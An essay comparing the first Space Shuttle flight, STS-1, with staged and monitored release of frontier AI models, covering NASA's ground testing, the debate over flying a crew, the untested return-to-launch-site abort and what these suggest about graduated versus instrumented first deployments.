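# The crewed first flight of the Space Shuttle and the staged release of frontier AI systems

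## The first shuttle flight and staged release of AI in outline

The Space Shuttle was a partly reusable American spacecraft that flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011. NASA launched the first mission, STS-1, from Kennedy Space Center in Florida on 12 April 1981. John Young, a veteran of four space flights, was the commander, and Robert Crippen, who had never been to space, was the pilot. They circled the Earth for a little over two days in the orbiter Columbia and landed in California on 14 April. No shuttle had lifted off under its own engines before STS-1, even without a crew.

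Developers of frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, face a similar choice whenever they finish a new model. They can learn much about it in the laboratory, but some things only when people use it for real work. A common approach is staged release, in which developers make the system available to successively larger groups and decide before each step whether to proceed. NASA had no such steps between the ground and orbit in 1981, so it relied on testing the parts heavily and observing the first flight closely.

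### The vehicle and its flight

The orbiter was the winged part of the shuttle, about the size of an airliner, with a cabin in the nose, a long cargo bay behind it and three main engines at the tail. Those engines burned liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen from the external tank, which was much larger than the orbiter and carried it on its side. A solid rocket booster stood on either side of the tank. Henry Dethloff's *The Space Shuttle's First Flight* puts the thrust of each booster at 2.65 million pounds. Each main engine gave 375,000 pounds at sea level, so the boosters supplied more than four-fifths of the thrust at liftoff. A solid booster cannot be shut down once lit, so the main engines started a few seconds earlier, while the vehicle was still fixed to the pad, and the computers checked their thrust before the boosters lit.

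NASA's *Space Shuttle Mission STS-1 Press Kit* (1981) gives the planned timing. The boosters would burn out and drop away 2 minutes and 12 seconds after liftoff, at a height of about 50 kilometres, and come down by parachute in the Atlantic. The main engines would run until 8 minutes and 32 seconds after liftoff, when the shuttle would be moving at 26,700 kilometres an hour. The empty tank would fall away about 20 seconds later and come down in the Indian Ocean. Two smaller engines on the orbiter would then fire twice to put it into a circular orbit 241 kilometres up.

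In orbit the crew had to open the cargo bay doors, because the radiators that shed the orbiter's heat were on their inner sides. If the doors stuck shut, Columbia would come home at the end of the fifth orbit. The return began with a burn of about two and a half minutes over the Indian Ocean to slow the orbiter. Half an hour later it met the upper atmosphere, where some 30,000 insulating tiles had to keep the heat from its aluminium structure. It then glided down without engine power and had one attempt at the runway.

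NASA had also planned several aborts, which are ways of giving up the mission and saving the crew. The choice depended on when an engine failed. After a late failure, Columbia could still reach a lower orbit. After a somewhat earlier one, it would go once round the Earth and land in New Mexico. An even earlier failure would force a return to launch site (RTLS) abort, in which Columbia would turn round in flight, use its remaining engines to cancel its eastward speed and glide back to Kennedy. The crew also had ejection seats in case they lost control below about 30 kilometres.

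### What NASA had tested by April 1981

The main engines had the longest test record. According to NASA's *45 Years Ago*, a history of the engine programme, single-engine firings began in Mississippi in 1975 and soon exposed serious problems in the high-pressure fuel turbopump, which forces hydrogen into the engine. From April 1978 engineers also fired three engines together, mounted in an orbiter tail section and fed from an external tank. An anomaly ended the first of these 18 firings after one second, but six lasted at least 520 seconds, the length of a powered climb to orbit. By NASA's count, the engines ran for more than 87,000 seconds, or about a day, before STS-1, across 575 single-engine tests and those 18. Dethloff gives a higher count of over 650 firings between 1977 and 1980. Test firings of the boosters began on a stand in Utah in July 1977.

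Engineers also tested the shuttle's main parts together. In 1978 and early 1979 they hung an orbiter and a tank in a test tower in Alabama, later added boosters, and shook the assembly to learn how it would vibrate during the climb. On 20 February 1981, with the complete vehicle on the launch pad, they fired Columbia's three main engines for 20 seconds without lighting the boosters.

The orbiter in the Alabama tests was Enterprise, a prototype that could not go to space but had already flown in the air. The Historic American Engineering Record's history *Space Transportation System* describes the Approach and Landing Tests of 1977, in which a modified Boeing 747 carried Enterprise on its back. The series began in February with three runs along the ground, followed by five flights with nobody in the orbiter and its systems off. The manager, Deke Slayton, cancelled a planned sixth because the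 early ones had gone so well. In June and July, two astronauts rode in Enterprise on three more flights, with its systems running but the orbiter still attached to the 747. Crews then released it five times between August and October, at heights of roughly 6 to 8 kilometres, and glided down in between two and five and a half minutes. For the first three glides, a fairing covered the blunt tail to smooth the airflow. For the last two, the orbiter flew without the fairing and carried dummy engines, so that it would behave more like a shuttle returning from orbit. The fifth glide ended on a concrete runway instead of a dry lake bed, and the landing exposed a problem in the flight control system.

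NASA had tested the shuttle before launching it, but had never flown the complete vehicle. Enterprise began its glides at about 500 kilometres an hour or less, and Columbia had to reach more than fifty times that speed. The main engines and the boosters had never fired together. No booster had separated from a shuttle in flight, and the finished heat shield had never been through reentry from orbit.

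On STS-1 in April 1981, the Space Shuttle became the first US crewed vehicle to launch without an earlier uncrewed powered test, meaning a flight of the complete launch vehicle under its own engines with nobody aboard. "No previous U.S. space vehicle has been manned on its maiden flight," NASA told reporters in the press kit. STS-1 was also the first crewed flight on solid rocket boosters. Apollo had flown on a Saturn booster without a crew in February 1966, almost three years before astronauts first rode a Saturn to the Moon. One of NASA's reasons for the change was that it had built the shuttle's controls for human pilots.

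### How an AI system reaches its users

No common standard fixes the stages of an AI release, and developers name them differently, but they usually follow the same order. The first is laboratory evaluation, in which the developer runs the model on prepared tasks and has testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Nobody relies on the model's answers yet. The second is internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff and systems use the model, before or without any outside release. The third is a limited preview, in which only selected outside organisations can use it. The fourth is general availability, when any customer or member of the public can.

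Monitoring is better thought of as running alongside every stage from internal deployment onwards, although such lists usually place it after release. People and automated filters examine records of what users asked and what the model did. If they find a serious enough problem, the developer can roll back the release by withdrawing the new model or update and restoring the earlier version.

In practice, developers follow these stages loosely. Staff may start using a model while evaluations are still running, and a small update may go to every customer at once with no preview. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. They then lose almost all ability to roll back the release, because nobody can recall the copies.

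### Watching a first use and working up to it

An instrumented first deployment is a first real use in which people record and watch behaviour closely enough for it to serve as a test. Graduated testing increases exposure or difficulty in steps, each of which must succeed before the next. Someone who tests in steps can find a fault at a small exposure and hold back the larger one. In a first deployment without earlier steps, people find the fault only once the larger exposure has begun. Instruments can then help with a rescue, if there is time for one, and help engineers repair the design before the next attempt.

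The Approach and Landing Tests were an almost pure example of graduated testing, since each group of flights added a little difficulty to something that had already worked. STS-1 was an instrumented first deployment, and its cargo bay was empty apart from two sets of instruments. The larger set, the Development Flight Instrumentation, was carried on the first shuttle flights to measure how the vehicle behaved. It included sensors and three tape recorders that could store 28 tracks of data at once. The smaller set measured accelerations and rates of turn. NASA also stationed an aircraft with an infrared telescope under the re-entry path to take one picture of the heat on the orbiter's underside.

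Only some of this information was available live. Eighteen ground stations relayed readings to Houston, and propulsion engineers in Alabama monitored their own hardware during the climb. But controllers lost contact with Columbia for about 21 minutes during re-entry, partly because of the hot ionised gas around it. Engineers could study the tapes from that period only after the crew had landed safely or died.

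A release can be staged and still begin with a large step, as the shuttle programme did. STS-1 was the first of four test flights, all with crews of two, and NASA did not fly the shuttle as an operational vehicle until STS-5 in November 1982. The first flight was also milder than later ones, with no payload and a flight profile that kept the loads on the structure low. Even so, the smallest step in the series was a complete trip to orbit and back.

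In AI, too, a limited preview with thorough logging is both a first real use for the participating organisations and a step towards general availability. A developer who opens a model to everyone on the first day and monitors the logs has an instrumented deployment, but not a graduated one. A developer who widens access on dates fixed in advance, whatever the logs contain, releases the model in steps but does not run a graduated test, because no step has to succeed before the next group gets access.

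The shuttle case can help answer whether a closely monitored first deployment can substitute for testing that reaches the public in graduated steps. People who disagree about this mostly disagree about narrower questions, such as how much a developer can learn from tests without users, how fast anyone would notice a fault and undo it, and who may fairly bear the risk in the meantime.

### What corresponds to what

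| STS-1 | AI release | Where the match is doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Launch vehicle | Model | NASA flew one Columbia. A developer can run a great many copies of a model at once, all with the same fault. |
| Crew | Users | Young and Crippen knew they were on a test flight and had trained for it. Many users of a new model do neither. |
| People under the flight path | Third parties | NASA could draw the flight path on a map beforehand. Nobody can do that for the people a model's output may affect. |
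| Sensors and recorders | Logs | A sensor reads a temperature or a load against a known limit. Someone has to judge whether a logged answer was harmful, and the log stops where the user's next action begins. |
| Abort | Rollback | An abort tries to save the people already exposed. A rollback protects later users and leaves earlier harm as it was. |

The comparison between crew and users is the weakest in the table. The closest counterpart to the two professional astronauts is probably the developer's own staff during internal deployment, who know the model is new and can report its behavior to the people who built it. Sensors and logs match better, at least in purpose, though a text log indicates danger much less reliably than a strain gauge measures the bending of a wing.

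A web search found no published work comparing STS-1 with the release of AI systems, so the comparison and the table are this report's own.

Writers on AI have drawn on spaceflight before, mostly on its disasters. Pike (2025), in *What Will Be AI's Challenger Disaster*, discusses the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986 and NASA's neglect of its engineers' warnings, and asks what it would take to reset the safety culture of AI. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, recommends an essay by Johann Rehberger on how organisations relax a safety rule a little further each time nothing goes wrong, a habit well known from studies of Challenger. Both are about organisations that had grown used to flying, but in April 1981 NASA was launching the shuttle for the first time.

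Arguments about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, also raise the problem of having to succeed on the first attempt. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* uses the example of Mars Observer, a probe that NASA lost after an eleven-month flight. The best guess is that a valve had leaked propellant vapour into the feed lines, which then exploded when the engine restarted. *A Closer Look at Before and After* argues that developers would have to make a superintelligent system safe before it is powerful enough to kill them, and so could never thoroughly test their methods in the conditions that matter. Readers have disputed the rocket comparison. In *The rocket alignment problem part 2*, an online discussion, one commenter doubts that anything has ever had to be perfect the first time. STS-1 fits neither side's argument neatly. It had to bring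 two men home on the first attempt, and it did, but the flight was far from perfect, and Columbia landed with 16 tiles missing and 148 damaged.

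## Why NASA put a crew on the first orbital flight

NASA argued at length about whether Columbia should carry a crew on its first flight. John Young remembered "many, many meetings" at which people wanted to send it up empty. In collectSPACE's *L+25 Years* (2006), an anniversary interview on a space history website, he said that John Yardley, who was in charge of human space flight at NASA headquarters, ended the argument by refusing to bring the orbiter in across California with nobody aboard. Robert Crippen gave the astronauts more of the credit. At a dinner covered in collectSPACE's *First space shuttle astronauts mark STS-1, STS-2 35th anniversaries* (2016), he said that he and Young had lobbied very hard for a crewed flight because they thought the mission would have "a better chance of success if we were aboard".

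In *Oral History Transcript*, Yardley (1998) recalled debating whether to put a crew on the first flight with Chris Kraft, who directed the Johnson Space Center in Houston, George Low, NASA's deputy administrator, the administrator, and several others. According to Spaceflight Now, Yardley was an engineer who had worked on the Mercury and Gemini capsules at McDonnell, which built them, before he joined NASA in 1974. He said an uncrewed flight would have cost billions and tied up engineers and factories in building a special vehicle of little use afterwards. He preferred to concentrate on making the shuttle work properly and to let the people in it decide what to do. He did not mention California or any lobbying when he described the debate.

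None of the three men gave a date. Kraft's *Oral History Transcript* (2009) gives 1976 as Low's last year as deputy administrator, so if Yardley remembered correctly who was there, the argument took place between 1974 and 1976, at least four years before the launch. NASA did not pick Young and Crippen for the test flights until 1978. They may have lobbied before that as ordinary members of the astronaut office, or defended a decision that others had already made. In *A repeat of the space shuttle's bold test flight* (Davis, 2017), the Smithsonian curator Mike Neufeld put the essential choice earlier still, saying that NASA decided relatively early in the shuttle's development that a pilot would have to fly the landing.

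These accounts are consistent if NASA settled on a piloted landing early and then rejected proposals to change that for years. This is a guess, because Young, Crippen and Yardley were all speaking from memory at least 17 years after the flight, and none of them cited a memo or meeting minutes. Yardley even credited the shuttle with "the first flight without men", when he obviously meant the first crewed flight without an earlier uncrewed one.

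### What a pilot could add

Crippen argued that people on board can deal with problems nobody has planned for. AmericaSpace's *‘When You Got Debts’* (2021) gives a fuller version of this argument from Fred Haise, who had flown Enterprise in the 1977 glide flights. Haise said that a crew could work around many problems and that this made a successful flight much more likely.

Yardley had seen a pilot's judgement save a mission in 1965. The engines under Gemini 6 shut down on the pad just after they lit, and under the rules Wally Schirra should have ejected. Schirra could feel that the rocket had not left the ground, so he stayed in his seat. His decision saved the spacecraft, and NASA launched it a few days later. The episode shows what an experienced pilot can do, but the main danger Schirra avoided was a risky ejection close to the ground, which was a danger only because the capsule had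 a crew.

The argument also covers only failures that the crew had time to notice and could remedy from their seats. The climb to orbit lasted less than nine minutes, and nobody in the cockpit could have done anything about a burst booster or a hole in the heat shield. Before the flight, the astronauts wrote procedures for every emergency they could imagine and do something about. In *Oral History Transcript*, Crippen (2006) thought that later flights had shown many of those emergencies to be unrealistic. His case for a crew depended on the emergencies they had not imagined, and no one could test it in advance.

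### What an empty orbiter would have needed

Columbia's computers already did most of the flying. They steered the vehicle and throttled the engines during the climb, and they flew most of the entry before Young took over for the landing. Even then, he moved the control surfaces only through the computers. Joe Engle, who commanded the second flight, said that a pilot communicated with the computers and the computers controlled the aircraft.

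Without a crew, the orbiter would still have needed a way to land and to work the switches. Crippen, for instance, started the units that powered the hydraulics about five minutes before liftoff. Young said that 154 of the switches worked through the software, sending a command through the computer to open or close a valve. An uncrewed version could presumably have issued those commands by program or radio signal, without new valves.

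Landing was harder. Haise thought that someone on the ground could have flown the orbiter by radio, but that programming it to do everything itself would have been very difficult. Radio contact was lost during re-entry but returned well before landing, so the loss would not have ruled out remote control. Soviet engineers later showed that a winged orbiter could land itself when their shuttle, Buran, landed automatically on its only flight. However, Buran flew seven years after Columbia, and its designers had planned for automatic landing.

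NASA correctly pointed out that it had built the controls for human pilots, but this was a partly circular reason for flying with a crew. The orbiter needed a pilot in 1981 partly because pilots had won an argument over its controls in the 1970s. collectSPACE reported Engle's recollection that early on, people in Houston told the pilots they could have a stick to hold, but "it won't be hooked up to anything". NASA had no money set aside for a new control system, so it offered them Apollo's hand controllers. These were far too stiff for landing an aircraft, and the pilots took a while to convince managers of this.

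Yardley's "billions" is a round figure from memory with no breakdown, and it looks high. Robert Thompson, who managed the shuttle programme from Houston, recalled in *Oral History 3 Transcript* (2000) that the White House would not let the programme spend much more than $1 billion in its most expensive year. NASA allocated about $5.6 billion to the shuttle from 1970 to 1978. Even $2 billion would have been more than a third of that, which seems a lot for adding an automatic landing to a vehicle that computers already flew.

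The figure is more believable if Yardley meant a separate vehicle, as his words suggest. But the proposals collectSPACE mentions were to modify the existing shuttle to fly by itself. Those would presumably have cost less, and Yardley's objection does not really apply to them.

Money was short. Kraft remembered fighting for $100,000 at a time to develop new technology, and said Yardley gave it begrudgingly because he had so little. An extra flight would also have taken time. After STS-1, NASA needed seven months to launch Columbia again, and it had no other orbiter that could go to space. An uncrewed flight would probably have delayed Young and Crippen's flight by at least that long, plus the time to design the changes it required.

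### California and the test pilots

The remark that Young attributed to Yardley was about people on the ground. Columbia would cross the California coast as a glider of about 90 tonnes on its way to Edwards Air Force Base. Young agreed that a crew was probably the safe way to do it. He said they had looked at California and found all kinds of places to land, and joked that these included the freeways.

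A pilot aboard could have protected people below if the orbiter was still under control but could not reach its runway. If it had broken up, the crew would have died and the wreckage would have fallen on the same places. A pilot on the ground might have steered it away from a town just as well, as long as the radio link held. Young did not say whether anyone had looked for a landing site with fewer people under the approach. To be aboard for the last few minutes, the crew also had to ride through the launch, which worried Young most.

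Habit and professional pride probably mattered as well. Neufeld told Davis that NASA had picked test pilots for Mercury in the late 1950s, and that they soon announced they would not just be passengers. Soviet planners chose young air force pilots instead and automated their spacecraft heavily. Yardley said that American pilots "would not hear of" the Soviet approach. Mercury could still fly itself, because NASA planned to launch it empty, and then with monkeys, before putting a person aboard. Nobody knew then whether an astronaut might become too ill in space to fly. By the 1970s people had lived in orbit for weeks, so the risk of illness was no longer a reason to automate.

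Young and Crippen were test pilots too, and they had an interest in the outcome. Young said that the twenty-odd astronauts in the office would all have killed to be on the first flight. Their enthusiasm is therefore weak evidence for their argument, though the argument could still be right. Crippen did not think that every new vehicle should carry a crew on its first flight. In 2017, when NASA was considering putting astronauts on the first flight of its next large rocket, he told Davis that flying it without them first seemed like "a good idea".

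### The engineer who wanted automatic equipment

Henry Pohl, a propulsion engineer at the Johnson Space Center who later directed engineering there, disagreed with the astronauts on nearly every point. In an interview that AmericaSpace quoted, he said he had seen no need to risk people and had doubted they would be as proficient as machines. He thought that by the late 1970s engineers could build equipment that would detect a fault long before a person could. He also expected the landing to be so hard that a machine should do it.

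He was surely right about speed. In the few seconds before the boosters lit, computers checked the main engines faster than any astronaut could have. But automatic equipment can only detect a fault if somebody has given it a way to measure that fault, and Haise and Crippen were mostly worried about faults the equipment had no way to measure.

His view of the landing also had some merit. Engle recalled delays of up to a second between a pilot's movement of the stick and the aircraft's response, which he called intolerable near the ground without very disciplined training. There was also a crew on board during the last Enterprise landing, when the control trouble occurred. Young later landed Columbia well, but he had been practising for about three years, and one good landing is not much evidence about which method was safer.

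An uncrewed test also lets engineers lose the vehicle without losing a crew, an advantage that does not depend on who flies better. Yardley knew this from Mercury. On the capsule's first uncrewed flight on an Atlas rocket, the vehicle broke up at about 9 kilometres because vibration had weakened the metal where the two joined. Yardley designed a band that successfully stiffened the joint. On a later test, the Atlas failed to steer soon after liftoff, and the escape system pulled the capsule clear. The capsule landed at the edge of the beach with a cracked heat shield, and by Yardley's account his team flew it again the next month.

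Those flights may have seemed less relevant by the time of the shuttle. Davis points out that NASA's rockets were exploding less often and that computer simulations predicted a vehicle's behaviour more accurately, which gave engineers more confidence in a first launch. But Young said in 2006, "We thought we knew a lot more than we did."

### Ground tests in place of flights

Without an uncrewed flight, NASA had to learn as much as it could on the ground. Engineers fired the engines, shook the assembled vehicle, and ran the flight software and electronics together in the Shuttle Avionics Integration Laboratory in Houston, which FlightGlobal described as basically a shuttle in a lab. Crippen represented the astronauts on a team of mission operations staff that worked out what the software had to do for the crew and the people on the ground. He took charge of the team when its first leader fell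 ill. He and Young also trained for longer than they had expected, because trouble with the engines and tiles kept delaying the launch. The main simulator came into use in 1978, and its instructors could eventually set off more than 3,800 different malfunctions.

A simulator is only as accurate as its builders' knowledge. Crippen said that the simulators did not work at first, and that the crew had to help check their accuracy while still writing the procedures they would practise on them. Before the first flight, only engineering data was available. If the engineers had misjudged how the air would push on the orbiter at high speed, the simulator would have reproduced the error, and the crew and flight controllers would have trained with it.

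Yardley also counted on redundancy, meaning spare units that can take over when one fails. He said that almost everything on the shuttle had triple redundancy, so losing a few units would not matter. The shuttle had even more redundancy in its five flight computers. Four ran the same software and compared their commands, so that three could overrule one that had gone wrong. The fifth held different software, in case an error in the shared software disabled the other four. This protected well against computer failure, but the orbiter had no backup for its wings or heat shield.

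Extra parts can even make a system less reliable, as Pohl had learned on Apollo. To satisfy a redundancy rule, engineers lined a propellant tank with three thin Teflon bags, one inside another. The weight of the propellant fell on one bag at a time and tore each in turn. A single thick bag worked, although it broke the rule.

Pohl (1999) still had great faith in ground testing, provided that engineers did it early and were free to fail. He described a titanium propellant tank for Apollo that sprang a small leak 28 days into a 30-day test. A laboratory blamed a fingerprint on the inside. Pohl accepted this, but two of his engineers did not, and one of them came to his office every morning until he agreed to test ten more tanks. One exploded after about 72 hours, and two others blew up before anybody could lower the pressure. The propellant's makers had changed their process, and the new version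 was corroding the metal. The tests caught the problem before it could kill anyone, but only because one engineer persisted. Pohl also said that no ground test could reproduce some conditions, above all a long period without gravity.

Deciding how much testing was enough was a matter of judgement. *From My Perspective* (Thompson, 2016) describes a dispute over whether to fire the main engines on the launch pad a second time, because tile repairs had taken so long after an earlier firing. Thompson's board discussed it for two hours without finding a specific reason to do it, but he ordered the firing because he thought it was prudent. Yardley called to say they didn't need it. Thompson refused to change his mind and made his case to NASA's senior managers and the administrator, who backed him unanimously.

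His chronology is hard to reconcile with AmericaSpace's account, which mentions only the February 1981 firing. But if he remembered the quarrel correctly, Yardley rejected an uncrewed flight and then tried to skip one of the ground tests that replaced it.

At least one fault got through the ground tests to launch day. On 10 April 1981, Young and Crippen were in their seats with nine minutes left on the countdown clock when the backup computer failed to synchronise with the other four. Engineers worked on the problem for hours before postponing the launch for two days. That evening they found the cause, a slight timing mismatch between the two sets of software. Nobody had fixed it during the months of laboratory work and simulation.

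## Why the suborbital and abort tests were rejected

Between the ground tests and the first orbital flight, NASA could have flown Young and Crippen on a short suborbital flight in Columbia. People at NASA apparently proposed this, and later accounts describe a version in which the crew would have deliberately performed a return-to-launch-site (RTLS) abort. Young argued against it, and Columbia went to orbit on its first flight.

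### How the shuttle would have turned back

The RTLS was meant for a main engine failure in roughly the first four minutes, or for another fault, such as a cabin leak, that made landing urgent. Around 1995 Bryan O'Connor, a former shuttle commander then running the programme from NASA headquarters, explained the procedure to Tim Furniss of the magazine Flight International.

Even if an engine failed at liftoff, the crew could not begin the abort until 2 minutes and 20 seconds into the flight. Each booster pushed so hard against the joint holding it to the tank that it could not separate until it had burned out, a little over two minutes after liftoff.

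The shuttle then kept flying away from Florida. A computer measured the propellant left in the tank and calculated how much further to fly before turning, so that the shuttle would have enough for the trip back with less than 2 per cent to spare. The tank had to be nearly empty before the orbiter could drop it and glide. Smaller engines and thrusters fired continuously to shed more weight.

Next the computer turned the orbiter and tank until they pointed back towards the launch site. By O'Connor's account, the shuttle was now moving backwards at about four times the speed of sound. The Los Angeles Times' 1996 news report *A Nightmare Option at NASA* gives a figure of up to six times. The remaining main engines braked the vehicle, but their thrust was less than its weight, so it sank tail first as it slowed. As the tank emptied and the vehicle grew lighter, it came to a stop, started back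 towards Florida and began to climb again.

Twenty seconds before the engines cut off, the vehicle would have pitched nose down so that the tank could separate safely. The tank had to come off at least 40 kilometres from the coast, and thrusters would have moved the orbiter away to avoid a collision. The crew would then have glided to the runway at Kennedy and landed about 25 minutes after liftoff. If another engine had failed on the way, they might have come down in the Atlantic. After 4 minutes and 20 seconds, the shuttle could no longer turn back.

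O'Connor said that NASA had certified the procedure "by analysis", meaning by calculation. Nobody ever flew it, either before the first shuttle flight in 1981 or later.

### Who proposed the test, and what Young said

The evidence for the proposal is thin. FOX 10 Phoenix's *6 things to know about the first space shuttle flight* attributes it to some NASA planners. Emily Carney, in the National Space Society's *When We Never Left Earth*, writes that "apparently" engineers wanted a suborbital first flight in order to try the abort. A December 2018 copy of Wikipedia's article on the mission, *sts 1*, attributes it to NASA management. These sources may describe one proposal or several, and none names anyone who proposed such a flight. When collectSPACE interviewed Young and Crippen in 2006, Young recalled the meetings about flying the shuttle empty, but neither man mentioned a suborbital or abort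 flight. That omission is weak evidence against the proposal because the interviewer had not asked about one.

Some online accounts add that Vice President Walter Mondale, as chairman of the National Space Council, suggested a suborbital flight to Dakar in Senegal. This is almost certainly wrong, at least as told. Mondale was vice president from 1977 to 1981, but President Nixon had abolished the council in 1973 and it did not return until 1989. Dakar did become an emergency landing site for shuttles that could not reach orbit, but according to Furniss, NASA introduced transatlantic landings later in the programme. The 2018 copy mentions neither Mondale nor Dakar in its account of the proposals, so somebody probably added them afterwards.

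The same article says that Young "overruled" the abort test, but he had no power to do so. He was head of the astronaut office and commander of the flight, but managers decided what kind of flight it would be. He could only persuade them, though it must have helped that he was one of the two people who would have flown the test.

FOX 10 Phoenix quotes two of Young's remarks about the test. He said there was no need to "practice bleeding", and in a better-known remark, apparently made later, he said, "Let's not practice Russian roulette, because you may have a loaded gun there." These are good evidence of what Young thought of the test, but because neither has a date or an occasion, they are weaker evidence of how he argued against it at the time.

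### A smaller step with its own danger

Young's comparison was unfair in one way, because engineers would have learned a lot from an RTLS, while surviving Russian roulette teaches nothing useful. In particular, they would have learned how the air and the engines' exhaust pushed on a shuttle flying backwards into both.

Young was right about the danger of a return-to-launch-site (RTLS) flight. It was a smaller step than an orbital flight by most measures. Columbia would have reached perhaps a quarter of orbital speed and landed in under half an hour, and its tiles would have faced much less heat. But the crew would still have had to go through the launch, which worried Young most. After the boosters dropped away, they would have begun a manoeuvre that a normal flight to orbit did not need.

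A smaller step is safer than a larger one if it leaves out some of the larger step's dangers and adds none of its own. The Enterprise glides came close to meeting this condition, because the crews practised the landing without a launch or a re-entry. A return-to-launch-site (RTLS) test would have avoided the return from orbit, but it would have added the turn back towards the launch site. The next crew would still have faced much of the risk of the first orbital flight, since they would have had to launch again and rely on an untried heat shield, although they would have known that the boosters worked and separated properly.

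A suborbital flight without the turn would have been a more sensible step. Columbia could have climbed normally, shut its engines down early and glided to a runway across the Atlantic. O'Connor described a transatlantic landing as much more like a normal entry. But NASA had not included one in its abort plans for STS-1, so it would have had to prepare a runway overseas and work out a new way of flying home. It is unclear from the accounts whether anyone at NASA seriously considered this.

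### The ejection seats

Young said that NASA gave him and Crippen ejection seats because the shuttle carried a range safety system, which could destroy it if it went off course. The seats might seem to make the first flight a good time to try something dangerous. Robert Gilruth, the first director of the Houston centre, had told Young that the shuttle would be as reliable as a DC-8 airliner and wouldn't need ejection seats. He said this while the two were on their way to look at the engine plants, at a time when the engines kept blowing up.

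The ejection seats were of little use during the climb. They worked only for its first 100 seconds, and the boosters burned for about 130, so the boosters would have been firing whenever the crew could eject. Anyone who ejected would probably have fallen through the flames behind the vehicle. In his oral history, Crippen said he did not believe a person could survive this, or that a survivor would still have a parachute. Young said they had more or less vowed not to eject while the boosters were burning unless they had to.

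During descent, the ejection seats could have saved a crew whose glide would end short of the runway. Crippen considered this an unrealistic failure for a return from orbit. It was more plausible in an RTLS, because another engine failure could leave the orbiter over the ocean with too little speed to reach Kennedy. The seats would therefore have made the last few minutes of a practice RTLS somewhat safer, but the turn would have taken place far too high for anyone to eject.

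Columbia was the only orbiter that flew to space with ejection seats, and NASA stopped using them after its four test flights. Young thought that calling the shuttle operational by then was "really reaching for it". Betancourt (2020) notes in *Escape from a Speeding Shuttle* that until 1986 an RTLS was the only way to survive an emergency early in the climb, and that it was survivable only in some cases. NASA therefore depended most on the RTLS after giving up the one piece of equipment that would have made testing it less dangerous.

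### When a risky test pays

A crewed test puts one crew in danger to make later crews safer. Whether it saves lives overall depends on how dangerous the test is, how much engineers learn from it and how often later crews need the abort manoeuvre. Nobody could measure its failure rate before anyone had flown it, so the numbers below are only illustrative.

Suppose that an untried RTLS kills the crew 30 per cent of the time, that a test flight cuts this to 10 per cent for later crews, and that one flight in 500 needs an RTLS. The test would then lose 0.3 of a crew on average. Lowering the risk of death in an RTLS by 20 percentage points would save 0.2 ÷ 500, or 0.0004, of a crew per later flight. It would therefore take 0.3 ÷ 0.0004, or 750, flights to make up for the expected loss from the test. The shuttle flew 135 times, so the test would have saved about 0.054 of a crew, less than a fifth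 of that loss.

More generally, if *f* is the failure rate before the test, *g* is the rate after it, and *r* is the share of flights that need the abort, the test pays after

*f* ÷ (*r* × (*f* − *g*)) flights.

If the test made the abort perfectly safe, *g* would be zero and *f* would cancel out. The answer would then be 1 ÷ *r*, or 500 flights, however dangerous the first attempt was. A crewed test can therefore save crews overall only if the programme expects to need at least one RTLS, because otherwise the test is likely to be the only RTLS ever flown.

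| Change to the example | Later flights needed before the test pays |
|---|---|
| No change | 750 |
| The test makes the abort perfectly safe | 500 |
| Count lives instead of crews, with two people on the test and seven on each later flight | About 214 |
| One flight in 100 needs the abort | 150 |
| Nobody is aboard for the test | None, counting only lives |

The result depends most on how often a crew would need the abort, and the shuttle's record leaves that rate uncertain. If the true rate had been one flight in 100, the shuttle would still have had about a one in four chance of completing 135 flights without an RTLS. There were also near misses. In 1994, computers shut down Endeavour's main engines on the launch pad. According to AmericaSpace's *‘I Wouldn’t Call it Fear’* (2014), a shutdown a couple of seconds later, after the boosters had lit, would have forced the crew to fly the first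 RTLS. In February 1996, a faulty gauge on Columbia showed one engine at 45 per cent power as the boosters lit. The crew reported it 24 seconds into the flight and waited another 11 seconds for Houston to tell them that all three engines were fine. The one engine that did shut down early in flight, on Challenger in 1985, failed just after the crew's last chance to turn back, and the shuttle reached a lower orbit than planned.

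The number of flights also matters. In the 1970s NASA expected to fly the shuttle hundreds of times, so a manager considering the test then would have used a larger figure than 135. With 500 flights planned and seven people on each, the test would have looked worthwhile in lives saved even if only one flight in 500 needed an RTLS.

However, the example probably overstates the value of the test. A single successful RTLS would not have shown that the failure rate was 10 per cent, because the test would succeed 70 per cent of the time even if the failure rate were 30 per cent. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely beforehand would be only 56 per cent confident of the lower one after a success. Most of the improvement would have to come from changes engineers made in response to the test's measurements.

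An uncrewed abort test would have risked no lives and could have started saving them on the next flight. NASA would still have risked its only spaceworthy orbiter. Furniss put the price of an orbiter at $2 billion in the 1990s, so a 30 per cent chance of losing one is an expected loss of $600 million. That is a very high price for saving an expected 0.054 of a crew, and NASA might reasonably have rejected an uncrewed test as well. But it would have been weighing money and delay against lives. NASA's decision to fly with a crew made the abort test much harder to justify.

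Capsule escape systems are easier to test because engineers can try them without launching the whole rocket. NASA did this for Apollo in November 1963 and June 1965. Its 2010 test for the Orion capsule cost $220 million, according to *NASA's Launch Abort Test Builds on 50 Years of Astronaut Escape Systems*. AmericaSpace's *PHOTOS* (2015) describes a similar test that SpaceX ran in May 2015 with a mock-up of its Crew Dragon capsule. SpaceX also planned a test in flight. The shuttle had no separate escape system for an early engine failure, so NASA would have had to launch the entire vehicle to test an RTLS. A developer, by contrast, can rehearse the rollback of an AI model without putting anyone in danger.

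### An escape route nobody had tried

Without a test, NASA was left with an abort that might not work. That could be worse than knowing it had no abort, because people may accept a launch more readily if they think the crew has a way back. If managers believed an RTLS would succeed nine times in ten when the true rate was one in ten, they were taking a much bigger risk than they realised.

Several astronauts had doubts about the RTLS. Young had long said that it could work only with divine help and more than one miracle. The Los Angeles Times quoted Michael McCulley, a former astronaut, as saying that some people called it "just something to keep you busy while you're waiting to die", though he did not know whether they were right. Andrew Allen, who commanded the 1996 flight with the faulty gauge, had practised the RTLS in simulators at least once a week for the previous year. He did not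 find it overly difficult, but he preferred not to be the first to try it. That year NASA's independent Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel called the procedure "fraught with potential for error in a high-stress abort situation".

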